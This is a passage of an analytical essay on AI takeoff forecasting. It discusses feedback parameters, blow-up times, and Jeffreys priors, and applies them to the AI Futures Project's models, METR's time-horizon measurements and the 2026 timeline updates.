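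Even among the explosive cases, the mean blow-up time is infinite, because values of $\varepsilon$ just above zero give enormous waits, as very low flood rates did in the single-flood example. A forecaster can therefore report a median but not a mean. Blow-up times also vary when $\varepsilon$ is known. In the random version of the equation, with $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and each improvement doubling capability, the middle 90% of blow-up times runs from about 10 to 32 months.

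Larger models, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), have many more inputs. This one simulates how AI automates first coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The group draws inputs from probability distributions and runs the model many times. It writes that data support only some of the parameter values and that "the rest are intuitive guesses", which readers can change on its website. The priors are therefore subjective. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, also adjusts the output by judgement. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and he raised this to 30%.

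In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published simulations of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software without additional computing hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, the simulations rely mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project instead relies on estimates of research taste. The two groups thus disagree about which observable quantity should determine the feedback, a question that comes before any choice of prior.

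An earlier timelines model from the AI Futures Project allowed each doubling of capability to take 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal criticized this assumption in 2025, partly because it builds a finite blow-up date into the forecast. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, the whole infinite series takes

$$d\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10d$$

months. A factor of 0.95 gives $20d$, and a factor of 1 gives no blow-up at all. This is the takeoff equation again, because each doubling in that equation takes $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before, and a factor of 0.9 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.15$. The short record of doublings can't easily distinguish 0.9 from 1.

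The newer model has a similar input, but it measures progress in effective compute (hardware combined with better algorithms) instead of months. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports that changing this input alone can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR argues that forecasters should use more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work.

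A reference prior could replace the guesses only if every input had a likelihood, and no data exist that could supply one for research taste in systems far beyond today's or for the limits of software efficiency. The forecaster would also have to choose one output as the parameter of interest. The date of automated coding and the time from then to superintelligence would generally need different priors, but forecasters usually publish both from the same simulations.

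Even the small equation shows how many choices this involves. If $g$ is unknown as well as $\varepsilon$, a single measurement can't separate them. The determinant of the information matrix is zero everywhere, so Jeffreys's determinant rule gives no prior. Now suppose the forecaster measures at months 6 and 12 and names $T^*$ as the parameter of interest. Write $h_6$ and $h_{12}$ for the values of $-\ln(1-t/T^*)$ at those months, and $h_6'$ and $h_{12}'$ for their derivatives with respect to $T^*$. The two-stage method gives

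$$p(T^*)\;\propto\;\frac{|h_6h_{12}'-h_{12}h_6'|}{\sqrt{h_6^2+h_{12}^2}}$$

if the bounded ranges it uses for the nuisance parameter are fixed in terms of $\varepsilon$. For blow-up dates between months 13 and 65, this puts about 91% of the probability within 24 months. If the forecaster fixes those ranges in terms of $g$, the figure is about 83%. The mass still piles up just after the last measurement, so naming the blow-up date as the parameter of interest does not free the forecast from the measurement schedule.

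New measurements have moved forecasts a long way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them expected AI to reach that point in 2027. They changed their minds without any new argument about priors, because a direct estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research bears closely on the feedback.

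### What to count as capability

The symbol $x$ has so far stood for "capability" as if everyone agreed on how to measure it. They don't, and the choice affects $\varepsilon$. Suppose one forecaster measures $x$ and another measures $z$, where $x=z^p$. Substituting this into the takeoff equation gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\frac{g}{p}\,z^{1+p\varepsilon}$$

The second forecaster finds a feedback parameter of $p\varepsilon$. If $x$ is proportional to the square of $z$, a feedback of 0.39 in $x$ is a feedback of 0.78 in $z$. Both forecasters get the same blow-up date, and Jeffreys's rule gives them matching priors for it. But a guess such as "$\varepsilon$ is probably below 0.5" means nothing until the forecaster names the quantity whose growth $\varepsilon$ describes, as Leamer wrote about $\rho$.

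Other conversions change the form of the equation. The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to set how much progress automated coding requires. An AI's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do software tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. METR's standard method assumes that the log odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises.

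Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures.

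This affects estimates of $\varepsilon$. If the ability of AI systems rose steadily, their true time horizon would grow rapidly while they passed through the flat stretch and then more slowly again. A forecaster who fitted the takeoff equation to horizons from the first part of that period would find strong positive feedback, while one who fitted it to ability would find none.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each AI system's ability as a number that does not refer to human time. After rescaling, these numbers match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. The published trend may therefore track ability well, with "time horizon" being a slightly inaccurate name for what it measures. This is reassuring about the trend so far but not about extrapolating it, because the tasks only go up to about 30 hours and nobody knows whether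 difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged a related weakness, that it is unclear which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other quantities for the model to extrapolate, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer coding uplift, and extrapolate it minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Extrapolating the uplift itself would give a different curve from the same measurements. The forecaster has to make this choice, like the choice between years and doublings of compute as a clock, before having a sampling model to which Jeffreys's rule could apply.
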